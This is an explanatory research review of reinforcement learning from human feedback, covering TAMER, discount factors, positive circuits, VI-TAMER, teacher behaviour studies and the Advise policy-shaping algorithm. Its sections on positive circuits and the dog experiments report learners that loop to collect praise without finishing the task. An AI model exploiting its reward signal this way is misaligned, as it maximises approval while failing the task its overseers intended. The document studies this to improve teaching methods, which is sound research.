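In their Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that the teacher's delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Time steps lasted about 0.15 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credit for each step is the time it overlaps with the window from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before the press, divided by 0.4 seconds.

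| Time step | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because the teacher could not have reacted to it yet. The learner multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results, and updates the model as if this blend were a single action. Suppose a simulated car accelerated left during the two older steps and right during the two recent ones, and the teacher presses +1. The blend is three-quarters left and one-quarter right. With one feature for each direction, both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.01, the weight for left would rise by 0.0075 and the weight for right by 0.0025.

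Some of the credit goes to the wrong action, but Knox and Stone expected the effect to be small because the method spreads credit over recent events. That is plausible if teachers are sometimes a little early and sometimes a little late. A teacher who always took a full second to respond would be a more serious problem, because the credit would miss the intended action every time. Knox and Stone based their delay distribution on William Hockley's 1984 measurements of response times in visual search tasks. The design paper suggested timing each teacher on such a task and adjusting the distribution to fit.

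The method also assumes that feedback refers to the past, although Sophie's teachers had often rewarded what they hoped would happen next. Knox and colleagues expected teachers to keep doing this. They compare it to a dog owner who shouts "No!" when the dog stares at a cupcake, to stop the dog from eating it. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone told teachers not to give feedback on actions they only anticipated. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, later adapted TAMER to accept feedback on what the learner was about to do.

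Knox trained the robot Nexi in 2013, assigning credit in the same way, with delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Knox and colleagues replaced the linear model with one that predicted human reward from similar situations the robot had already experienced. They also shrank its predictions towards zero, so that one or two harsh punishments early in training would not make the robot avoid an action completely.

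### Tetris

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall onto a board one at a time, and the player tries to arrange them into complete rows, which then disappear. The game ends when the pile reaches the top. Knox and Stone's learner chose the final position of each piece from a list of legal placements. Its features were based on how a placement changed the board, including the column heights and the number of holes. The teacher had until the next piece landed to judge the previous placement, so the learner did not need the delay calculation.

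Nine people trained the learner, five with a background in AI and four with no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told them nothing about the features or the algorithm. By the third game, the learner was clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with results others had reported for programs that learned without a teacher.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
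|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two are policy-search methods, which play many games with one set of weights and use the scores to choose the next set. TAMER became a decent player far sooner, but these methods eventually became thousands of times better. The gap in early learning is a little smaller than it looks in the table, because an earlier version of the relational learner had reached about 42 lines by its third game. Its developers rejected that version because its performance had dropped again by the fifth.

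TAMER stopped improving early. Most teachers quit giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could train the learner to play any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method was the cause, rather than a limit on what people can judge about Tetris. Some much stronger programs also used a linear function of the same features, so the features could support far better play. In an informal analysis, Knox and Stone attributed the problem to small updates with a constant step size, which had also hindered attempts to teach Tetris with Q-learning and Sarsa. They also suggested that a linear function might be able to describe a good policy but not a teacher's approval.

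Later Tetris experiments with undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin better show how widely results vary. In one, Knox and colleagues randomly assigned 79 people to three groups. One group taught a learner that always took the action it predicted the teacher would like most, as TAMER normally does. In the other two, the learner sometimes chose actions it predicted the teacher would like less. The researchers wanted to know whether teachers would give more feedback if the learner chose worse actions when feedback dwindled.

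The results fell into two clusters. By the ninth test, 23 of the 79 learners were clearing at most one line per game and 47 were clearing more than 100, so an average would describe very few of them. Most of the failures seem to have come from the misbehaving groups. After the researchers excluded people who barely responded or stopped early, 16 of the 17 remaining ordinary TAMER learners consistently cleared more than ten lines. Across all participants, misbehaviour made the learners worse. It may have drawn more feedback from the successful teachers, but the evidence for this was marginal.

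In the other experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching, and 30 believed they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their learners performed about equally well. This fits the idea that TAMER needs people only to judge, not to plan lessons, although Knox and colleagues note that the algorithm may have been robust to differences in the feedback.

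### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The environmental reward is −1 per time step, so a higher total means a faster route. Nineteen people each trained three learners for twenty episodes, where an episode is one trip to the goal. Knox and Stone discarded each person's first learner as practice.

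They compared the results with two Sarsa learners that used the same kind of linear model but learned from the environmental reward. They tuned one, Sarsa-3, to maximize total reward over three episodes, and the other, Sarsa-20, to maximize it over twenty. On average, TAMER beat Sarsa-3 throughout. It beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Over all twenty episodes, TAMER collected more reward than either.

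Learners trained by the best five teachers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. The algorithm and the task were the same, so most of this gap presumably reflects the teaching. Some of it must be luck, since Knox and Stone chose the best and worst teachers partly from the same runs they then reported. A computer science background apparently did not explain the gap, since the four teachers without one did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

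### What the teacher needs to know

Both experiments show that people who cannot program can teach a TAMER learner, but they provide less evidence that people can teach a task they cannot do. Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, concludes that teachers do not need detailed knowledge of how to perform the task. But for Mountain Car, Knox and Stone sent AI students and postdocs instructions to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy, paying particular attention to exactly when the car should change direction. These teachers had learned to do the task before they taught it. The Tetris teachers had no such preparation, but Knox and Stone do not report how well they played.

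The largest study of TAMER took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where visitors aged 6 to 72 (209 adults and 352 children) trained learners to play the video game Infinite Mario. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, found that learners could succeed with both adults and children as teachers, which is evidence that TAMER works for people other than researchers and their students. Teachers gave slightly more feedback when they could see how their learner ranked against those of their family or friends, but the improvement in the learners' scores was not statistically significant.

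Knox and Stone have better support for their claim that a TAMER learner's performance depends on the information the teacher provides. If the teacher cannot distinguish a good move from an excellent one, the learner can't either, unless its model happens to generalise well from the teacher's other judgements. The same problem arises if the teacher sees the difference but doesn't give feedback that reflects it. The Mountain Car instructions listed settling for a car that was "good enough" as one of the biggest dangers to the results. The learner's own model can limit performance even further, as it probably did in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later replaced the simple model with a neural network.

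### Bringing the environmental reward back

When a task has a programmed reward, ignoring it wastes information. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human reward and programmed reward as complementary. Human reward carries a lot of information about each action, but people make mistakes, get bored and have low standards. The programmed reward provides little information at a time, but it is flawless by definition because it determines which policies are optimal.

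They tested eight ways of using a finished Ĥ to help a Sarsa learner in Mountain Car. They took one Ĥ from a teacher near the middle of the original nineteen and another from the best teacher, and let each combination learn for 500 episodes. The most effective method changed only how the learner chose its actions:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a)]

Here "argmax" means the action that makes the expression in brackets largest. Sarsa learns Q from the environmental reward as usual, while Ĥ steers the learner towards actions the teacher would approve of. The weight shrinks by 2% after each episode, so after 100 episodes it is about 13% of its starting value. The learner therefore keeps the early benefit of the teacher's evaluations, while the teacher's mistakes gradually lose influence. With either teacher's model, this method collected more reward over the 500 episodes than Sarsa or TAMER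 alone and also ended at a higher level.

These gains depended on some favourable choices. Knox and Stone reported each method with the best of several settings, and most of the methods worked much better when Sarsa started with low estimates of Q. With high initial estimates, the estimate for any action the learner tried soon fell below those for untried actions. Steering the learner towards the teacher's preferred actions therefore made those actions look worse.

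Adding Ĥ to the environmental reward, also with a shrinking weight, worked fairly well too. This is somewhat surprising, since the 2009 design paper had argued that mixing the two signals destroys information. When they are added, the learner treats a judgement that already accounts for the future as one more reward to sum over time. A follow-up, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found more consistently that influencing the choice of action works better than altering the reinforcement learning update. It also let people give feedback while the learner was learning from the environmental reward, so a teacher could step in whenever they wanted to change the learner's behaviour.

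One of the less successful methods in the 2010 study used Ĥ only to estimate how good each state was, by taking the highest prediction for any action there. It then rewarded the learner for moving to better states, which had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that the teachers' feedback indicated which action was preferable in a given state but little about which states were preferable. They add that the teachers may have learned to give feedback this way because TAMER used no other kind.

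## 2012 to 2015: how far ahead a learner should look when people give the reward

A TAMER learner ignores any approval it might earn later, so its discount factor γ is 0. In 2012 Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, pointed out that every earlier system for learning from human reward had also discounted the future more heavily than is usual with a programmed reward, where researchers rarely set γ below 0.9. Cobot's developers used 0.7 and Sophie's used 0.75. A system for training the controller of a prosthesis used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one. Nobody had remarked on this pattern before, and Knox and Stone had to email other researchers to get some of the figures.

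*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes two objectives. The task objective is what the teacher wants the learner to do, such as reaching a goal quickly. The learning objective is what the algorithm tries to maximise, such as the discounted sum of the teacher's rewards. The learner has no access to the task objective, so the designer can only choose a learning objective that should lead to the right behaviour. A learner can therefore collect a lot of reward while doing the task very badly.

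A learner that looks further ahead would demand much less foresight from the teacher. Knox and Stone compare teaching a myopic learner to micromanagement. If γ is close to 1, the teacher could in principle reward only the goal and leave the learner to find the way there. The learner might then find a better route than the teacher knows, or a new route if something blocks the old one. But this only works if the learner can safely add up the rewards people give.

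### Positive circuits

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to leave through the door at the end of a corridor. The teacher gives +1 for every step towards the door, including the last, and −0.5 for every step away from it. The task is episodic, meaning it consists of separate attempts, each ending when the robot goes through the door.

When the robot is one step from the door, it can leave and collect a final reward of 1. It can also step back, which costs 0.5, and step forward again, which earns 1 and returns it to the same place. If it does this for ever, its return is

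−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.82, so a robot that looks far enough ahead will never leave. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 24.6, so the teacher would have to give a reward of about 25 for the last step to make leaving worthwhile. At γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough.

Knox and Stone use "positive circuit" for a sequence of actions like this, which returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. Researchers who wrote reward functions by hand had run into such circuits in the late 1990s. Knox and Stone argued that human reward makes them especially likely, because people tend to give more praise than punishment. Sophie's teachers had done so, as had 45 of 46 people who trained TAMER learners in two earlier experiments. Those 45 included eight whose learners could not clear even ten lines in a game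 of Tetris.

One solution is to make the task continuing. When the robot goes through the door, the designer puts it back at the start of the corridor, and it keeps collecting reward without a break. Reaching the goal in an episodic task stops the reward, but here it lets the learner walk down the corridor again and earn +1 at each step.

| γ | Step back and forth for ever | Leave, episodic task | Leave and start again for ever, continuing task |
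|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | 100 |

The same change also protects the learner from a teacher who is generous at every step. If a teacher adds a constant c to the reward for every step, the return of every policy in a continuing task rises by c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, the same constant favours policies that take longer to finish.

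### A version of TAMER that plans ahead

To test these ideas, Knox and Stone needed a learner that could look ahead by any chosen amount. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns the reward model Ĥ as TAMER does, but then treats its predictions as the rewards in a Markov decision process. It works out the value of each state by value iteration, a standard planning method that repeats the update

V(s) ← max [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

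for every state. The learner then takes the action with the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). At γ = 0 the second term disappears, leaving TAMER.

Unlike TAMER, VI-TAMER has to know in advance where each action leads. This was easy in the main experiments, because the task was a maze with only 30 squares. The program updated the value of every square about 40 times between moves, so its behaviour was close to optimal for whatever the teacher's rewards currently implied. If it failed to reach the goal, the cause was probably the learning objective rather than poor planning.

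### Looking ahead in episodic tasks

Knox and Stone first took reward models that 19 people had produced earlier when training TAMER in Mountain Car, and used them as the reward function for a version of Sarsa, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner practised for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top of the hill. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 learners collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars at γ = 1 and found that all five were moving in loops.

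However, these teachers had trained a learner with γ = 0, and might have given different rewards to one that planned ahead. So in the second experiment, people recruited online taught VI-TAMER directly, training a simulated robot frog to find water in the maze. The shortest route took 19 moves. To learn the task, the participants first steered the frog to the water three times themselves, and then had a practice session as teachers. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each participant to one of five discount factors and ended training after five successful trips or 300 moves. They analysed 42 sessions.

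Success fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, but their significance tests imply that the frog completed all five trips for 10 of 10 teachers at γ = 0, for 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, for 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and for 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The groups are small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is too large to attribute to chance.

Within each group, the teachers whose frogs reached the water all gave a lower ratio of reward to punishment than the teachers whose frogs never did. This makes sense if reward was keeping the frog from finishing, but is hard to explain if reward simply measured how well the frog was doing. One teacher in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the frog hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

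Knox and Stone also searched the 42 learned reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them. Half of the teachers who punished more than they rewarded had still created one. A teacher can avoid creating a positive circuit by punishing every move, which makes the frog hurry to the goal to escape further punishment. But few people would think of this, and punishing every move gives up most of the information that evaluations can carry.

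### Making the task continuing

The third experiment used the same maze, but the frog went straight back to the start whenever it found the water. Knox and Stone analysed 107 sessions. The frog completed all five trips for 14 out of 20 teachers at γ = 0.9 and 19 out of 23 at γ = 0.99. Success at γ = 0.99 was at least as common as at lower discount factors, and the link between harsh teaching and success disappeared. At γ = 1, 12 out of 23 teachers succeeded, although this setting makes little sense for a task that never ends, because the total reward can be infinite. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first consistently successful training of a non-myopic learner by live human reward.

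They then tested whether the successful frogs had learned more than a route. They started each frog from each of ten squares off the shortest path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful frogs found the water from all ten, and frogs with lower discount factors did worse. Then they blocked the shortest path near the water. Nine of the 19 frogs at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 12 at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

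Knox and Stone take this as evidence that the far-sighted frogs had learned about the goal itself. The first test is weaker support than it seems, because a frog that plans ahead has reason to return to any path where it earned praise, even if it places no value on the water. The second test is harder to explain this way, but the water was also the way back to the start of a well-praised route. Either way, planning ahead made the frogs more adaptable, though about half of them still failed when their usual route was closed.

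### When the learner cannot plan for every state

Updating every state many times per second is possible with 30 squares but not in most realistic tasks. Common algorithms such as Q-learning mainly update the states that the learner visits. Knox and Stone therefore built a variant, aVI-TAMER, that simulated 40-step paths from its current position and updated only the states along them. It still planned ahead, with γ = 0.99, but updated mainly nearby states.

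In the fourth experiment, which covered 59 sessions, this brought the problem back even in the continuing maze. The frog first reached the water after a median of 70 moves with the original VI-TAMER and 250 with aVI-TAMER. aVI-TAMER did about equally well in both versions of the task, so making the task continuing no longer clearly helped.

The likely reason is again that people give mostly positive rewards. All state values started at zero. Praise raised the values of states near the frog, which received the most updates, while distant states stayed at zero. The frog therefore preferred the places it already knew. It could only learn about the rewards near the water by going there, and the zero values gave it no reason to go.

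An obvious remedy is to give unexplored states high initial values, so that the learner visits them. Knox and Stone object in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* that the teacher would have to watch the learner try everything, including actions the teacher had just punished. The learner would seem unresponsive, and training would lose the speed that makes human reward attractive. In their 2014 article, they are a little more hopeful about mildly optimistic initial values, such as an estimate of the average reward, but they did not test them.

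The fifth experiment reused the 19 Mountain Car models and made that task continuing as well. The Sarsa learner, which also concentrates its updates on states it visits, now did better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99 it took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode, but it still performed poorly above 0.9. It did best at γ = 0.7, where it beat a fully myopic learner by only about eight steps, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

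The sixth experiment added a black pit to the frog's maze, closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the attempt, so a teacher who punished every move would teach the frog to jump into the pit as soon as possible. Knox and Stone analysed 59 sessions, again with γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER in the continuing maze did best on every measure they compared. In the episodic maze, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER. A worse planner like aVI-TAMER can do more of what the teacher wants when the learning objective is wrong, and Knox and Stone suspect that it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

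Knox and Stone conclude that designers should use myopic learning for practical applications, since most real tasks are too large for VI-TAMER's kind of planning. They still expect the greatest future gains to come from learners that look ahead. All the evidence comes from two simple tasks, and they warn that different instructions or a different way of giving rewards could change the results.

### Rewards as incentives or as messages

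Knox and Stone attribute positive circuits to people's generosity with praise. Psychologists studying how people teach animals and children have suggested a more basic explanation, that people don't intend their rewards to be added up.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two accounts of what a teacher expects from a learner. In the first, a reward is an incentive. A parent gives a toddler a sticker for using the toilet because the toddler likes stickers and will want another. In the second, a reward is a message, and the parent expects the toddler to understand that the sticker means "that was right". The two accounts often predict the same teaching, but they differ when positive circuits are possible. A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid creating circuits, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them. If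 rewards are messages, the teacher has no reason to worry about circuits, because telling the learner twice that a step was right does not make the step twice as attractive.

The test used a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog had to walk four steps along a path from one corner to the house in the opposite corner, keeping off the four tiles of flowerbed. Participants responded to each step on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1). If a teacher rewards correct steps and punishes wrong ones, the dog can walk most of the way along the path, cut back through the flowers and start again, collecting four rewards and two punishments on each lap.

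In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog. On average, the lap through the flowers earned +1.20. People seemed to think the praise would outweigh the punishments for the dog, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the data using each participant's own view of what the dog would prefer, and found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit.

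The average response across all the steps was almost neutral, at −0.03. Teachers can therefore create a positive circuit without being generous, as long as they praise each correct step about as strongly as they punish each wrong one. This may be why half of the mostly negative teachers in Knox and Stone's maze also created circuits. The finding held in a follow-up with 80 people, whether the scale offered only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, or only words.

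### Teachers who did not change course

People might start by rewarding every correct step and then phase the rewards out, as a good incentive scheme would require. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. On the eighth and final day, after two perfect days, the dog walked the lap through the flowers. It still earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 teachers gave it a net reward.

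In a longer version with 41 new participants, however, the lap earned an average of only +0.19 after seven perfect days, which was not significantly different from zero. Rewards for correct steps had fallen steadily, although they had not disappeared. Ho and colleagues point out that other circuits may have remained, and that anyone trying to remove circuits could have done so much faster. But their simple version of the message account does not predict the decline, since a correct step remains correct however many days have passed.

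The strongest evidence comes from three further experiments, with 180 people in each, in which the learner really did respond to feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. They considered every possible target policy π* and updated its probability by

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

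where fᵢ is the feedback for action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and Π means multiplying over all the feedback so far. A reward makes policies that include the action more likely, and a punishment makes them less likely.

Human teachers got all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they could reliably get only the learners that interpreted feedback as evidence to enter the house as well. The reward maximisers tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. They could be trained, since simulated teachers succeeded with all six algorithms by rewarding only the final step and punishing the dog for entering the flowers or walking backwards. But human teachers did not cut their rewards for correct steps more when a learner was exploiting them than when it was not. In one experiment they gave slightly more to the learners that were best at exploiting them. The results were much the same when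 the pupil was a four-year-old boy learning to keep his muddy feet off a white carpet.

This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze, where teachers gave far-sighted frogs a larger share of punishment. The two findings may be compatible, because a frog that goes round in circles makes more wrong moves, so its teacher will punish it more often without changing what they think each move deserves. However, at least one of Knox and Stone's teachers adapted deliberately, and people might do so more often if they had longer than the ten short days Ho and colleagues gave them.

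If people use rewards as messages about individual actions, that supports TAMER's decision to treat each reward as a label instead of adding them up. But some people seem to use rewards to show which actions are allowed, not which are correct. In the first dog experiment, 16 of the 39 people approved of almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. A myopic learner could not tell from such feedback which way to walk, and making the task continuing would not help much, because pacing back and forth would earn about as much as going home. These people were judging single steps by unfamiliar dogs, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of general rules. When people taught one learner over several days, they usually gave enough information for it to find the house, provided it treated their feedback as messages.

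## 2013 to 2021: judgements from a teacher who is sometimes wrong or silent

If a button press is a message about which action is right, the designer has to decide how far the learner should trust it. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) addresses this question with Advise, an algorithm for learners that also receive environmental reward. The teacher may label an action "right" or "wrong", and the learner uses these labels to calculate how likely each action is to be the best one in that state. Griffith and colleagues call this policy shaping because the labels directly affect the learner's choice of action without changing its rewards.

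### How Advise weighs the labels

Advise describes the teacher by a single number, the consistency C (the probability that a label is correct). Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the probability of these labels is proportional to C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it is bad, the "right" labels are the mistakes, and the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r × C^w. If both possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is good as

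C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

where d = r − w. Only the surplus of "right" labels matters, so 12 "right" and 10 "wrong" labels count for as much as 2 "right" and none "wrong".

With C = 0.8, a surplus of two labels gives a probability of 0.94. With C = 0.55, the same surplus gives only 0.60, and reaching 0.94 takes a surplus of 14. The surplus for a good action also grows more slowly when the teacher is less consistent. It grows by an average of 2C − 1 per label, which is 0.6 for C = 0.8 and 0.1 for C = 0.55. Reaching 0.94 therefore takes three or four labels on average with C = 0.8 and about 140 with C = 0.55.

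This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in a state can be good. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that only one was. A "right" for one action is then also evidence against the others, and the probability that action a is best is proportional to

C^d(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of d over the other actions)

Once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, each is proportional to (C / (1 − C))^d(a). With C = 0.8, each surplus label makes an action four times as likely relative to the rest.

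The learner then multiplies these probabilities by those it has derived from environmental reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action and so can estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Suppose the can-collecting robot's experience gives the desk a probability of 0.7 and the kitchen 0.3, and the teacher has given the kitchen a surplus of two labels. With C = 0.8, the kitchen's weight is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 against 0.7 for the desk, so the robot chooses the kitchen 87% of the time. With C = 0.55, the kitchen's weight is 0.45, and the robot chooses it 39% of the time.

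Griffith and colleagues make strong assumptions about the teacher in Advise. They assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors come from noise in communicating it. They also assume that each label refers to the action the learner has just taken, and that silence carries no information.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, the learner had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid without hitting a car or falling into water. A person had marked the best action in every state, and a program used these answers to produce labels with a chosen frequency and consistency.

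They compared Advise with three of the methods that Knox and Stone had tried in Mountain Car, all of which turn labels into numerical rewards. Action biasing adds the teacher's reward to the action values, reward shaping adds it to the environmental reward, and control sharing sometimes lets the teacher's preferred action override the learner's choice. In the table, 0 means that the learner collected as much reward over 300 games as it would have without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum possible.

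| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
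| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The original paper's table swaps the frequency and consistency values printed under two of its headings, but the headings themselves agree with the text.)

Advise did best in six of the eight cases. With the least consistent teacher, whose labels were 55% correct, it gained almost nothing, and its advantage was that it did no harm. The comparison favoured Advise, because Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, while they tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and did not retune them. When they varied the size of the reward in action biasing, large rewards worked well with the 80% teacher in both games, but with the 55% teacher they made the Pac-Man learner much worse than it was with no teacher. A designer would therefore have to retune action biasing for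 each teacher.

The other three methods also depended on the size of the task, because they reduced the teacher's influence on a fixed schedule. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, that influence faded before the learner could make much use of it, and the three methods did about as well as learning without a teacher. Advise still learned faster, with no change to its settings.

The designer will rarely know C exactly. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the teacher's help. Assuming 1.0 made learning faster in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare. At C = 1, a single mistaken "wrong" rules out the best action, and if the learner never takes that action again, the teacher cannot correct the label.

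Later experiments also found that a moderately unreliable teacher may not help much. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, trained a neural network on a teacher's labels to predict whether an action was best, so that a simulated robot arm could use the feedback in states without labels. When every label was correct, the arm collected 16% more reward during learning than it did without a teacher. When 75% or 60% of the labels were correct, the difference was not statistically significant, even though the researchers again supplied the true C. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), learners whose feedback was 80% correct did about as well as learners with no teacher, while those whose feedback was 95% correct did about as well as those with a perfect teacher.

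### Whether counting labels turns them into values

Griffith and colleagues argued that Advise was better because it did not convert feedback into a reward or a value. A reviewer of *Policy Shaping* objected that Advise did convert it, since it counts the labels and uses the total. Griffith and colleagues replied that the total only helps to estimate how likely an action is to be the best one, and that the learner never uses it to calculate future reward.

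The algebra partly supports the reviewer. Many learners choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q / τ), where Q is the action value and τ controls how random the choice is. Multiplying this by (C / (1 − C))^d gives

exp(Q / τ + d × ln(C / (1 − C)))

Each surplus label therefore adds a fixed bonus to the action's score, much as action biasing does. The bonus is 1.39 when C = 0.8 and 0.20 when C = 0.55.

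But Griffith and colleagues are right that this is an important difference from reward. The learner never passes the bonus back to earlier actions, so it has no reason to walk in circles collecting praise. The size of the bonus also depends on how often the teacher is right, which researchers can measure, whereas action biasing assigns an arbitrary number of points to "right".

Advise therefore cannot represent how much better one action is than another. Extra labels only increase its confidence that an action is right. TAMER, by contrast, moves towards the same prediction of +1 whether an action receives one +1 or ten, but a teacher can teach it to prefer an excellent move to a good one by pressing the button twice for the excellent move.

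### What labels can reveal about the teacher

With enough labels, Advise will find the best action for any known C except 0.5. At C = 0.55, after 1,000 labels for each action, the best action has an average surplus of 100 and every other action has an average of −100, while chance typically shifts these totals by only about 30. A teacher who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time. With C = 0.2, the best action tends to build up a negative surplus, but C / (1 − C) is 0.25, so a surplus of −2 gives 0.25 to the power of −2, which is 16, the same as a surplus of +2 gives at C = 0.8. At C = 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the labels have no effect.

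This argument requires the teacher's errors to be independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. More labels would then only make the learner more confident in the mistake, as with any systematic error.

Good teachers may also change their labels on purpose. Another reviewer of *Policy Shaping* gave the example of training a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels would guide exploration and environmental reward would then teach the final behaviour. Their reply is reasonable for the tasks Advise was designed for, but a learner with no environmental reward would be left with a large surplus of positive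 labels for approaching the chain.

There is a more basic problem if C is unknown. Suppose a teacher has labelled the kitchen "right" 80 times out of 100, and the desk "right" 20 times out of 100. The kitchen may be the better choice, with C = 0.8, or the desk may be better, with C = 0.2. Both explanations give these labels the same probability, so more labels from this teacher cannot show which is correct. The labels show how far C is from 0.5, but not whether it is above or below.

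If there are at least three actions and only one is good, the learner can tell from the labels whether the teacher is usually right or usually wrong. A teacher whose judgements are correct only 20% of the time (C = 0.2) would usually approve of every action except the best one. But in many tasks several actions are acceptable. The designer can also assume that people are right more often than not, which is usually sensible. Otherwise the learner needs some evidence about the best action that does not come from the teacher.

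### Checking the teacher against environmental reward

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, obtained this evidence from the learner's own experience. Their version of Advise starts by assuming that C is 0.5 and then alternates between two calculations. It first estimates P, the probability that an action is best, from environmental reward and from the labels, using the current value of C. Then it updates its estimate of C to

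(P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / total number of labels

If an action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, the new estimate is 0.74 when P is 0.9 and 0.26 when P is 0.1. The algorithm repeats the two calculations and averages the results over the states the learner visits to get one value of C for each teacher.

A test in Pac-Man used eight simulated teachers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each labelled about a fifth of the actions. All eight estimates of C converged on the true values, and the learner did better than one that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. With only one teacher, a C of 0.2 was about as helpful as a C of 0.8, as the theory predicts. But the learner performed much worse when it assumed 0.8 regardless of the teacher's true consistency.

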